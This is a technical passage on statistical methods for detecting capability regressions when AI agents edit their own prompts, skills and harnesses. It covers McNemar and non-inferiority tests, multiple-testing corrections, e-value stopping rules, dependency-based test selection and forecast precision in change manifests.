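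Tests that do not call a language model run much faster. The harness suites that Cheng and colleagues generated took an average of 3.5 seconds per decision. Their method favours smaller suites once the tests are good enough at detecting faults. Across three language models and 129 pieces of software, the average suite had between 29 and 39 tests. Without this preference, the averages rose to between 59 and 85, and the suites scored slightly lower on coverage and fault detection. An engineer can therefore run a small suite after every edit and save the full agent tasks for edits that pass it or for overnight runs.

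## Telling a real loss from random variation

An unchanged agent can by chance fail tasks it passed earlier, so before blaming an edit for such failures, an engineer needs to know how many previously passed tasks the old version would have failed on a second run.

### Losses in an unchanged agent

Suppose an agent passes a task with probability p. The chance that it passes one run and fails the next is

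p × (1 − p),

and the chance of the reverse is the same. At p = 0.8 this comes to 0.16. If an engineer runs the same agent twice on 100 such tasks, it will appear, on average, to lose 16 tasks and gain 16.

Sixteen losses is the most to expect from an agent with an average pass rate of 80% on 100 tasks. An agent that always passes 80 of the tasks and always fails the other 20 has the same average but shows no losses. Real benchmarks fall in between. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a coding agent on 32 tests. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. The easiest way to measure how unstable a particular suite is, therefore, is to run the current version of the agent on it twice before testing any edit.

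Whole-benchmark scores also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using three models in various settings. They ran each setup ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, which can grow because an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. In two runs at temperature zero, an agent had to extend the part of a web framework that splits results into pages. Its first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were the same in both runs. In one run, the agent then searched a single file and later put the new code in the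 wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Some models' scores vary more between runs than others'. Over three runs of the web-development benchmark in *EvoWeb* (2026), Claude Fable 5's score varied about a sixth as much as the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. An engineer who switches models should therefore measure the variation again.

### Comparing two versions with McNemar's test

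Both versions should attempt the same tasks, because otherwise one might score lower only because its tasks were harder. Tasks that both versions pass, or both fail, do not help to show which is better, so in a test published in 1947, the statistician Quinn McNemar used only the tasks whose result changed. If the edit made no difference, each of these is equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

Take a capability with 10 lost tasks and 3 gained. The chance of at least 10 heads in 13 tosses is

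(286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 2¹³ = 378 / 8,192 ≈ 0.046,

where the four numbers count the ways of getting 10, 11, 12 and 13 heads. Ten gains and three losses would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided test doubles the figure to about 0.09. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the edit had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this one just misses.

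Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues use the one-sided version in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) because they are looking only for losses. That version gives a p-value of 0.046 for the same 13 tasks, which counts as significant. Either choice is defensible if the engineer makes it before seeing the results. The choice doesn't change the strength of the evidence, which is moderate.

When there are no gains, a one-sided test needs at least five losses to reach significance (1/32 ≈ 0.03), so one run per version can never show a significant loss in a group of four tasks. A severe loss can still be significant in a small group. The 15 calendar tasks in the 200-task example had eight losses and no gains, which gives a p-value of 1/256, or about 0.004.

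Kübler and colleagues show why the balance of losses and gains matters more than their total. They compared a Llama model with compressed copies of itself on 25,282 questions. One copy's results differed from the original's on 8.7% of the questions, but its losses and gains almost exactly balanced. Another copy's results differed on 9.0%, with roughly 1,240 losses and 1,040 gains. Its score fell by 0.8 points, with a p-value of 0.00002. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would have overstated the uncertainty and made this small loss harder to detect.

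Like a pass rate, however, the test measures only net change. To check a suspected loss on a single task, an engineer has to run both versions on that task several times. In one of Wang and colleagues' command-line tasks, the starting agent succeeded in all eight runs and a modified agent in four of eight. If the four failures were distributed at random among the 16 runs, all four would fall on the modified agent about 4% of the time (70 of 1,820 possible arrangements). But the researchers picked this task because it had changed so much. Among dozens of tasks, a few will show a result this unlikely by chance.

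### How much testing a five-point loss takes

The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the loss and on how many results change. Rearranging a formula from Kübler and colleagues gives

N ≈ f × (1.645 + 0.842)² / δ² ≈ 6.18 f / δ²,

where f is the share of tasks whose result changes and δ is the net loss as a fraction. The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate of a one-sided test at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a loss of this size.

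| Share of tasks that change result | Tasks needed for a 5-point loss | Tasks needed for a 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 247 | 62 |
| 20% | 495 | 124 |
| 32% (every task at p = 0.8) | 791 | 198 |

Few benchmarks have 247 tasks for a single capability, let alone 791, so testers usually repeat a smaller number. With 20 tasks at a pass rate of 80%, each version would have to attempt every task about 40 times, for 1,600 runs across the two versions. At the banking agent's cost of $0.78 a run, checking one capability after one edit would cost about $1,250. The result would also apply only to those 20 tasks, and would be weak evidence about calendar work in general if they happened to be unusual.

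A change in the overall score of a benchmark is easier to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that two runs of each version on their 500 tasks are usually enough to detect a five-point change. Detecting a two-point change takes nine runs of each version, and a one-point change takes 36. These figures again account only for variation between runs, not for the choice of tasks.

One way to save money is to drop tasks whose results rarely change. Kübler and colleagues had a model answer 12,032 exam questions ten times each and found 5,604 that came out the same every time. When they tested a compressed copy of the model, the remaining questions included 2,116 of the 2,472 results that changed. Dropping stable tasks makes sense for compression, which tends to change answers that were already uncertain. It is riskier for an agent that edits its own code, since a broken tool can cause failures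 on tasks the agent has always passed. A failure on one of those tasks also takes few repeat runs to interpret. If an agent normally passes a task 98% of the time, it will fail twice in a row by chance in only one of every 2,500 pairs of runs.

### Testing many capabilities at once

An engineer who tests twelve capabilities at the 5% level has up to a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm, even if the edit did nothing. One common correction, Holm's method, keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Another, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the capabilities it flags.

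Both begin by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, then 0.05/10 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/12, finds the last one that is within its limit, and flags it along with everything above it in the list. Here are invented results for twelve capabilities, with one-sided p-values:

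| Capability | Lost | Gained | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 12 | 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| File search | 10 | 1 | 0.0059 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| Spreadsheets | 9 | 1 | 0.0107 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| Web forms | 8 | 1 | 0.0195 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| Code repair | 10 | 3 | 0.0461 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| Seven others | | | above 0.05 | | |

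Without a correction, the engineer would report five losses. Holm's method flags only the calendar, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first three. Benjamini–Hochberg is probably the better starting point for a regression check, because a false alarm requires a few more runs, while a missed loss may reach users. The engineer can then rerun the flagged capabilities and judge them on the new runs alone. The first results are biased toward showing a loss, because they were the reason those capabilities were flagged.

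Kübler and colleagues suggest three tests for when the only question is whether anything has got worse. The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from every capability and applies McNemar's test once. The max-drop test takes the capability with the strongest evidence of loss, then uses simulated coin tosses to estimate how often the worst of that many capabilities would look as bad by chance. Fisher's method combines the capabilities' separate p-values and falls between the other two tests.

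The 200-task example had 20 losses and 30 gains overall, so the pooled test gives a p-value of 0.94 and no sign of a problem. The max-drop test gives a p-value of about 0.007 for the calendar tasks, even after allowing for the other two groups. Like an average score, the pooled test can miss damage to one capability when an edit improves the rest.

### Testing many versions in sequence

A self-modifying agent may also test hundreds of edits on the same tasks. If 100 edits have no effect and each faces a test with a 5% error rate, about five will pass by chance. The common rule of keeping whichever version scores higher lets through many more, because when two versions are equally good, the new one scores higher a little less than half the time.

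Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, describes a loop that shows both the value of paired tests and the trouble with repeating them. The agent answers questions about long chat histories. A language model studies its failures and writes a repair, usually to the prompt, and the loop keeps the repair if accuracy on 100 withheld questions does not fall. Nakajima ran the loop five times, each with a different selection of questions, and compared the first and last versions:

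| Gained | Lost | Change in points | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | +10 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 2 | +8 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 2 | +6 | 0.109 |
| 7 | 2 | +5 | 0.180 |
| 7 | 6 | +1 | 1.000 |

Two of the five results are significant on their own, but only the first remains significant after correcting for five tests. Nakajima urges caution even there, because that run had used the same 100 questions to approve four repairs in a row. In the weakest run, the loop accepted six repairs, including one that gained five questions and lost five, and another that gained seven and lost six. A rule that accepts any net result of zero or better will keep accepting changes like these for as long as the loop runs.

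*SAGE* requires every edit to pass a paired test. Gaining five tasks and losing three would raise the score, but the one-sided p-value is 0.36, so the old version stays. Gaining eight and losing none gives 0.004 and can pass. The rule can also count each loss more heavily than a gain. If a loss counts double, the test checks whether gains make up more than two thirds of the changed tasks. Ten gains and two losses have a p-value of 0.02 with equal weights but 0.18 when losses count double, so the edit would fail under the stricter rule. A separate condition limits the share of previously solved tasks that an edit may break. However, the 5% error rate applies to one comparison, and *SAGE* does not control how errors build up when later edits are tested on the same tasks.

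### Tests that allow early stopping

McNemar's test assumes that the engineer fixes the number of tasks beforehand. If they check the p-value after every task and stop as soon as it drops below 0.05, they have many chances to get a significant result by luck, and the real error rate rises well above 5%. An e-value, a measure of evidence that works like the winnings in a betting game, avoids this problem.

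ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses one to decide whether an agent should keep an edit:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same task. If both pass or both fail, go on to the next task.
3. If only the new version passes, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the old version passes, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the edit as soon as the stake reaches 20.
5. If the tasks run out first, keep the old version.

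Eight gains in a row raise the stake to 1.5⁸ = 25.6, so the edit passes at the eighth. With one loss, it needs ten gains to pass. If the new version is no better than the old one, each bet is at best fair, so the stake's average value never exceeds 1, however long the betting continues. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Because this limit covers the whole run, the loop can check the stake after each task and stop at any point.

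ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their own prompts for primary-school maths problems. In one experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied from run to run. When the loop kept whichever prompt scored higher on 40 problems, it accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72 to 100% brought no improvement on 120 fresh problems. The weakest model ended up about five points worse than it began. With PACE, the loop accepted fewer than one change per run on average. In another experiment, the prompt contained a harmful instruction that the loop could remove. PACE accepted only that repair, while choosing the higher score led to about two further changes, most of them useless or harmful.

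Many of the false changes did no damage, because the count includes edits with no effect. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did almost as well as PACE, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring evidence before accepting a change. The advantage of using an e-value is that testing can stop early. In the second experiment, PACE needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the rule of choosing the higher score.

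An engineer could reverse the same bet to watch for regressions, multiplying the stake by 1.5 for each lost task and by 0.5 for each gained one, and raising an alarm at 20. Ten losses and three gains would leave the stake at 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5³ ≈ 7.2, normally without an alarm, though eight losses at the start would have set one off.

### An error budget for the whole run

PACE limits the error for each edit, so a long run can still collect false improvements. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit for the entire run. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. The statistical version accepts strong evidence in place of a proof, and shares out a total error budget among its tests. With a budget of 0.05, the k-th test gets

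0.05 / [k(k + 1)],

which is 0.025 for the first, 0.0083 for the second and 0.0042 for the third. However many tests there are, these amounts never add up to more than 0.05, so the chance of ever accepting a useless change stays below 5%.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated two steps of this with an image classifier. For each step, they drew 25,000 images at random, with repeats, from a large pool. The first change passed easily: the new version got 3,941 images right that the old one got wrong, and 954 wrong that the old one got right. The second change had looked slightly better during development, but in the test it had 401 gains and 405 losses, so the system kept its existing version. This does not show that the second change was harmful. On a further 12,804 images, the changed version scored 0.04 points higher than the one it would have replaced.

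The budget makes small improvements harder and harder to accept. In one simulated setting, a test limited to 512 observations detected a modest gain 29% of the time at the ordinary 5% level, but only 5% of the time at the level allotted to the tenth test. The budget's practical benefit is also unclear. In another set of simulations, 0.15 to 0.20% of runs accepted a useless change with the budget, compared with 3.35 to 3.95% when each test had its own 5% limit. Nearly all of the difference came from changes that neither helped nor hurt, so an engineer worried mainly about lost abilities would gain little from the budget.

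### Reusing one set of tasks

All of these calculations assume that the edit does not depend on the test tasks. This assumption fails once an agent proposes new edits after seeing how earlier ones scored. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warned in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing test data this way easily leads to overfitting, in which changes suit the particular test examples but do not help elsewhere. Correcting for the number of tests is not enough, because scores on the same tasks have already influenced which edits the agent tries next.

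A method called REUSE, from Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, limits what the agent can learn. It tells the agent only whether an edit passed, and never reveals a score or the result on any task. The evaluation set can then influence later edits only through the sequence of past decisions. REUSE counts every sequence that could have occurred and divides the error budget among them. In round t, with a edits accepted so far and K candidates per round, each candidate gets

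0.05 / [t(t + 1) × (a + 1)(a + 2) × C(t − 1, a) × K^(a+1)],

where C(t − 1, a) is the number of ways to place the accepted edits among the earlier rounds. With one candidate per round, the first gets 0.05/(2 × 2) = 0.0125. By round 10, after two acceptances, the figure is 0.05/(110 × 12 × 36), or about one in a million.

To pass at that level, an edit must gain at least 20 tasks and lose none, or win by a larger margin if it loses some. No edit could pass on a benchmark of 100 tasks where only 10 results change. REUSE is therefore suited to evaluation sets with thousands of examples, which agent benchmarks rarely have. It also can't be used with a repair loop in which an agent reads its failed tests, unless those tests come from a separate set.

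Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that repeatedly adjusts a program for classifying forest types, using 30 runs of 200 rounds and 2,000 evaluation examples. A rule that chose the best score accepted about 390 changes in total, 75 of which brought no improvement on fresh data. Increasing the evaluation set to 10,000 examples barely helped, since the rule still accepted 71 useless changes. REUSE accepted about 96 changes with the smaller set, and all of them were real improvements. But a simple paired test at the 5% level was enough to cut the useless changes from 75 to 4, so for most engineers adding that test is the important step.

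### Showing that a loss is small

Every rule from *SAGE* to REUSE requires proof that a new version is better. These rules protect mainly against false improvements, and an edit can pass all of them while destroying a small capability if it gains enough elsewhere. Testing for losses instead creates another problem, because a non-significant loss is not evidence of no loss. The test may have had too few tasks to detect one. For example, in one of Nakajima's runs, the withheld questions included six that could not be answered from the chat history, and the agent handled all six correctly before and after the repair. An agent with a true pass rate of only 61% would still handle all six correctly about one time in 20.

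Non-inferiority testing deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains for prediction models, the engineer first chooses a margin, the largest loss they would tolerate. The test then assumes that the new version is worse by at least that much, and clears it only if the data make this implausible. With L lost tasks, G gained and N in total, the worst plausible change in score is roughly

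(G − L)/N − 1.645 × √(G + L − (G − L)²/N) / N.

The edit passes if this figure is above minus the margin. Here are four possible results for one capability, with a margin of five points:

| Tasks | Lost | Gained | Change in points | Worst plausible change | Significant loss (one-sided)? | Loss shown to be under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 | −7.0 | −12.8 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −11.6 | No | No |
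| 100 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −4.0 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 30 | 10 | −2.0 | −3.0 | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary significance test would wrongly pass the capability in the second row. Its score has not changed, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a drop of more than 11 points. The loss in the last row is almost certainly real, but small enough to accept under the engineer's rule. The formula is an approximation and is unreliable when only a few results change, so in those cases the engineer needs an exact method or more runs.

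The margin should depend on how much harm a failure would do. A margin of five points might be reasonable for drafting emails but far too large for asking permission before deleting files. Engineers also have to set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always choose one that lets a favoured edit through.

Non-inferiority tests need a lot of data. If a harmless edit changes 10% of results, each capability needs 247 tasks for the edit to have an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin. Detecting a five-point loss takes the same number. If twelve capabilities must all pass and their results vary independently, a harmless edit's chance of passing falls to 0.8¹², or about 7%. Bringing it back to 80% would take about 560 tasks per capability. Most teams will have to accept wider margins for most capabilities and keep strict ones for the few that matter most.

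Small losses can add up even if every update passes the test. If the test allows each new version to score up to five points below the last, ten updates that each lower the score by four points would all pass, but together they would lower it by 40. Wu and colleagues note that Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in medical software in 2021, under the name "bio-creep". The remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed one as well as with its predecessor. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) does this by limiting how far performance in any category of tasks may fall below its starting level or its best.

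## Tracing which capabilities depend on the part being changed

Repeating every stored task often enough to detect a small loss takes a lot of compute, so engineers look for tasks they can leave out. If an agent solved a task without using the part that an edit changes, the edit probably won't affect that task. In the simplest form of change-impact analysis, engineers therefore record which components the agent used to solve each task, and after an edit they rerun only the tasks that used the changed component.

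### PowerPlay's lists of dependent tasks

Schmidhuber proposed the method for PowerPlay, in which a modified solver must still do every earlier task. The solver's components can be pieces of program code or single weights in a neural network. Each component has a list, empty at first, of the tasks whose current solutions use it.

1. When a candidate edit changes some components, combine the lists for those components.
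2. Retest only the tasks on the combined list.
3. If the edit passes, add the new task to the list of every component its solution uses.
4. Correct the entries for older tasks, since the edit may have changed which components their solutions use.

Suppose a solver has learned 100 tasks, and an edit changes two components, each listed as used by five tasks. At most ten old tasks need retesting. If the solver then learns 900 more tasks that use other components, the same edit still requires at most ten tests. The number of tests depends on how many tasks use the changed components, so it need not grow with the total number of tasks learned.

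Schmidhuber describes a variant that needs even less retesting, in which the solver can add components but not change the ones in use. In its simplest form, each task has a number that calls up its own subprogram, so a new task cannot break an old one and no retesting is necessary. However, the solver then can't handle a new task with old code alone, and storage eventually runs out, which forces tasks to share components. Sharing makes a solver more general but lengthens the lists of tasks that depend on each component.

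### Finding dependencies in ordinary software

Programmers can find dependencies by analysing code or by watching it run. A static call graph, built without running the program, shows which functions call which others. *An Exploration of Agentic Information Fusion for Test Maintenance Prediction* (Liu, Mohammadiha and Gay, 2026) evaluates MAST, a tool that uses such a graph, on 21 Java projects at the telecommunications company Ericsson. When a function is edited, MAST finds the tests that call it directly and also looks for tests that resemble the edit in wording or purpose. MAST predicts which tests a programmer must rewrite or delete, not which will fail, but an engineer can use the same graph to choose tests to rerun. The engineer should also follow indirect calls, because a test may call a function that in turn calls the edited one.

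Static graphs show little about which tools an agent uses for a given task. The harness typically sends the task to a language model and runs whichever tool the model names, so the source code connects every task to every tool. Only a dynamic trace, a record of what happened during a run, shows which tools the agent used.

*A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) combines traces with a comparison of the old and new code. The method represents a program as a graph, with a node for each statement and an edge for each possible step from one statement to the next. It runs every test on the old program and records which tests cross each edge. After a change, it follows the old and new graphs in parallel from the start. Wherever an edge leads to different statements in the two graphs, it selects every test that crossed that edge in the old program.

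One of their examples is a procedure that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1, which should produce an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. An edit adds a statement to the error branch and mistakenly deletes one from the loop that processes valid numbers. The empty-file test reaches neither change, so the method selects only the other two tests. If the edit had instead put a new check at the top of the procedure, the method would have selected all three.

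A selection method is safe if it never omits a test that could reveal a fault in the new version. Rothermel and Harrold prove that theirs is safe under controlled regression testing, where only the code changes. Under that condition, a test that runs the same statements in the same order as before must give the same result. Any test that newly fails must therefore run changed code or have run code that the edit deleted. The proof assumes that the engineer has already removed tests that no longer match the program's requirements.

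Agents rarely meet this condition. A model's output varies, and Chawla and Koul also point to changing outside data and retries that alter the number of steps. Replaying recorded outputs restores control over the ordinary code in a harness. In their six incidents, full replay reproduced each run identically 20 times. Testing edits to a prompt or skill still requires live model calls.

The time saved by selecting tests depends on how much the tests overlap. Rosenblum and Weyuker applied a selection tool called TestTube to 31 versions of KornShell, a command-line program. It selected every test for 80% of the versions. The suite had only 16 tests, many of which used all the program's components. Recording dependencies also takes time, so selection is worthwhile only if the whole process takes less time than running the omitted tests.

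Some tools keep simpler records. Ekstazi, for example, tracks which files each test uses, so it may select more tests than necessary. *Names Are All You Need* (2026) presents a safe selection method for Python, which is common in agent harnesses.

### Learning which tests to run

Another approach is to train a model on past test results to predict which tests a change is likely to break. Meta's predictive test selection halved the infrastructure cost of testing code changes while still reporting more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure can be higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to expose it. If a change breaks three tests and the system has an independent 5% chance of skipping each, it will skip all three about once in 8,000 cases.

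*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) uses the locations of a test and a changed file in the project's folders to estimate how closely the two are related. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) addresses projects that have no record of past failures. Most new agents also lack such a record.

Even with a long record, it is hard to predict which tasks an edit to an agent will affect. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) instead estimates the agent's score on the full benchmark from past results and part of a new run. This saves money when an engineer needs only the overall score, but the evaluation did not test how well the method detects regressions.

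### A dependency record for an agent

Many agents already keep the necessary traces. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) gives the example of asking an agent for events in Munich in English, Chinese and German, then checking that each trace shows the right tool and city. To build a dependency record, the engineer would save which skills, tools, memory entries and harness functions the agent used on each stored task.

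The engineer should trace several runs of each task and combine the components they used, because an agent may solve the same task in different ways. If it loads a skill in 30% of its runs, a single trace has a 70% chance of missing that dependency. Five traces would all miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

Here is an invented record for a suite of 60 tasks:

| Component edited | Tasks that used it | Tasks that did not |
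|---|---|---|
| Invoice skill | 9 | 51 |
| File-search tool | 31 | 29 |
| Code that retrieves memories | 52 | 8 |
| System prompt | 60 | 0 |

After an edit to the invoice skill, the engineer reruns the nine tasks that used it. They also rerun ten of the other 51, chosen at random, in case the record is incomplete. This takes 19 runs instead of 60.

Suppose the edit secretly broke five of the 51, and a broken task fails every time. The chance that the sample contains none of them is

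(41 × 40 × 39 × 38 × 37) / (51 × 50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ≈ 0.32.

The sample therefore misses all five about 32% of the time. The risk depends strongly on how many tasks the edit broke and how many the engineer reruns:

| Other tasks rerun | Chance of missing 1 broken task | Chance of missing all 5 | Chance of missing all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 32% | 9% |
| 20 | 61% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 41% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

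A small sample can detect widespread damage, but it is unlikely to detect the loss of one task. The engineer would have to rerun 23 of the 51 to bring the chance of missing all five below 5%. Drawing a new sample after each edit also helps. If the damage persists, three samples of ten will all miss it only about 3% of the time, although the engineer must then work out which of the three edits caused it.

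If a task in the sample fails, the engineer should repeat it with both versions to check whether the loss is real. If it is, the record is missing a dependency. The engineer can then no longer rely on the record to leave out the other 41 tasks, and should run the whole suite.

Some evidence suggests that edits to narrow skills do little damage. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) examines edits to skills for simulated household tasks. None of 27 accepted edits to specialised skills caused a consistent failure on a task the agent had previously solved, though eight led to at least one failure on a previously stable task. Seven accepted edits to shared skills were tested across six families of tasks, and two of the 42 comparisons showed a loss, each of a single task. But acceptance checks had already rejected candidates that did more damage, so these figures understate the risk of an untested edit.

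### Text that the model reads on every task

Every run uses the system prompt, an agent's standing instructions, so a dependency record selects the whole test suite whenever the prompt changes. But the damage may be much narrower. *CASPER* (2026), which presents a method for deciding which groups of tests to run first, includes data on two prompt changes, one of which made results worse in 28 of 52 groups and the other in 12 of 60. Engineers can't use a dependency record to identify the affected groups in advance, so they have to run everything or rely on a forecast.

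A skill can also affect tasks in which the agent never uses it. Many agents put the name and description of every skill in the system prompt and load a skill's full instructions only when the agent chooses it. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compares agents with and without skill libraries on office tasks. In one task, the agent had to calculate a moving average of a customs-duty rate. It correctly answered 37.708% without skills, but answered 38.757% with each of three libraries, although it never opened a skill. Tank and Nama link the change to the words "revised" and "customs" in two of the skill descriptions.

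They attribute 14 of the 81 losses on financial document questions and 70 of the 243 on spreadsheet tasks to descriptions alone. These counts are rough because each agent attempted each task only once per condition and one author classified the losses. The descriptions also helped on more tasks than they harmed. Still, the Codex agent opened a skill file on at most 1% of the 392 spreadsheet tasks (about four) and lost between 23 and 27 with each library. Some of those losses must be due to chance or to a grader fault that Tank and Nama identified, but tests chosen from a usage record would have skipped nearly all of them.

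An engineer should therefore treat an edit to a skill's description like an edit to the system prompt. An edit to the skill's full instructions mainly affects tasks that load them. To measure the two effects separately, Tank and Nama recommend testing the agent with no skills, with descriptions only, and with complete skills.

### New skills that displace old ones

A new skill has no usage history, so a dependency record selects no tests when an agent adds one. But the agent may start choosing the new skill for tasks that need an old one. *Skill++* (2026) gives the example of an agent that no longer opens a working skill for writing AI papers because it chooses one for biology papers with the same name and description.

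In the main experiment, a language model chose up to five skills for each request while the library grew from 27 skills to 731. The model initially chose every necessary skill for 115 requests, but by the end it failed on 62 of them. In 46% of 200 errors analyzed, the model chose a similar new skill instead of the right one. In another 41.5%, generic or duplicate skills filled the available places. Skills that resembled the old ones were added on purpose, so an ordinary library would probably have fewer such errors.

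*Skill++* rewrites each new skill's name and description to distinguish it from similar older skills. When choosing from the full library, the model picked every necessary skill for 76.3% of requests with the rewritten descriptions and 36.4% with the originals.

An engineer can check for displacement without running every task in full. After adding a skill, they can repeat only the selection step for all 60 stored tasks. That step took two model calls per request in the *Skill++* experiments. If the agent chooses different skills for seven of the tasks, those seven need a full run. Results on the other tasks could still change because of the new description, so running a random sample of them in full is still useful.

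### Components that interact

A dependency record lists the tasks that use each component, but it does not show how components affect one another. Lin and colleagues tested these effects by adding parts of the finished AHE harness to the starting agent one at a time. On Terminal-Bench 2, memory alone raised the pass rate by 5.6 points, new tools by 3.3 and middleware by 2.2. The middleware makes the agent check its work before finishing. These gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness raised the pass rate by only 7.3.

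The new system prompt explains part of the gap, because on its own it lowered the pass rate by 2.3 points. Including it reduces the sum to 8.8 points, and the remaining difference of 1.5 is equivalent to little more than one of the 89 tasks. The interactions are clearer when the tasks are split by difficulty:

| Added to the starting agent | All 89 tasks | 4 easy | 55 medium | 30 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
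| Memory | +5.6 | −37.5 | +5.4 | +11.6 |
| Tools | +3.3 | −12.5 | +9.1 | −5.0 |
| Middleware | +2.2 | +12.5 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| System prompt | −2.3 | −12.5 | 0 | −5.0 |
| Sum of the four | +8.8 | −50.0 | +18.1 | −0.1 |
| Complete harness | +7.3 | +12.5 | +10.0 | +1.6 |

On medium tasks, the score changes from adding each component alone sum to 18.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 10. Overlap can produce such a gap even when components don't interfere with one another. If memory and tools each enable the agent to solve the same task, that task counts twice in the sum but only once in the combined result. On easy tasks, three of the four components lowered the score when added alone, yet the complete harness solved all four tasks. With so few tasks, chance may explain much of this, but components can also depend on each other. Lin and colleagues found that the system prompt's advice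 needed the other three components to be effective.

When two edits pass separately, the engineer should therefore install both and rerun every task that used either changed component. Skills can also fail in combination. *SkillAligner* (2026) attributes 28.6% of the regressions caused by retrieved skills to skills that did not work together. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), 70 of 72 skills would have passed a test on their own, but every pair interfered when a model had to use both in a single call. Those skills were in the models' weights, so the result may not carry over to written skills. When an engineer replaces a skill, the paper suggests retesting the skills trained alongside it.

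Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, but a small test of the new part can show where full tests are most useful. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that use separate neural networks to reach, grasp, lift and place an object. A dependency record can show which sequences use a retrained network, but not whether the network now performs worse. Their method first tests the new network on its own step and runs the whole sequence only when that result leaves the outcome uncertain.

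On 48 replacements in a task where two robot arms fit a peg into a hole, this method matched the reference verdict 81% of the time. Running the whole sequence for every replacement matched it 75% of the time and took twice as much testing. The difference is only three cases, too few to show that the first method is more accurate. The task also suited the method, because one network succeeded 88% of the time on its own step and none of the alternatives exceeded 32%. On a door-opening task, a much better network for the final step did not improve the whole sequence, so testing one part can mislead when another part determines the outcome.

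## Forecasting which tasks an edit will fix or break

When an agent edits its system prompt, a language model might be able to narrow down the tests, which a dependency record cannot do. The model would read the edit and predict which tasks it would help or harm. These forecasts take little compute compared with running the tasks, and the next round of tests shows how many were right.

### The change manifest in AHE

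Lin and colleagues built forecasts into AHE, their method for letting an agent modify its own harness. For each edit, the agent writes an entry in a change manifest that gives the failures that prompted the edit, their likely cause, and the files changed. The entry also lists the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. In every round, AHE ran all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 twice, compared the previous round's lists with the tasks whose results had changed, and reverted edits that had not worked. Lin and colleagues checked nine rounds of forecasts this way.

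An agent was finishing its work and then deleting the result while tidying up, so one edit made the command-line tool block such deletions. The entry for that edit listed four tasks it should fix. Three of them recovered in the next round, including an image-rendering task that had failed both runs before the edit and passed both after it. The fourth improved only partly.

Edits can also fix tasks that are not in the forecast. An earlier edit added eight general rules to the system prompt, and its forecast listed 14 tasks. A database-recovery task was not on the list, but it went from one success in two runs to two successes in two runs and stayed there for the rest of the experiment.

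### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of forecasts that come true. Recall is the share of actual changes that the forecasts named. Here is an invented round, with numbers close to AHE's averages:

| | Tasks named | Tasks that changed | Named and changed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3/9 = 33% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Losses | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 = 20% | 1/5 = 20% |

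Forecasts need to be scored on both recall and precision. An agent could get a recall of 100% by listing every task as at risk, but its precision would then be only 5/89, or 6%. It could raise its precision by naming only the task it was surest about, but it would then miss the other tasks that broke.

Over the nine rounds, Lin and colleagues found that AHE forecast fixes much better than losses:

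| | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Losses | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

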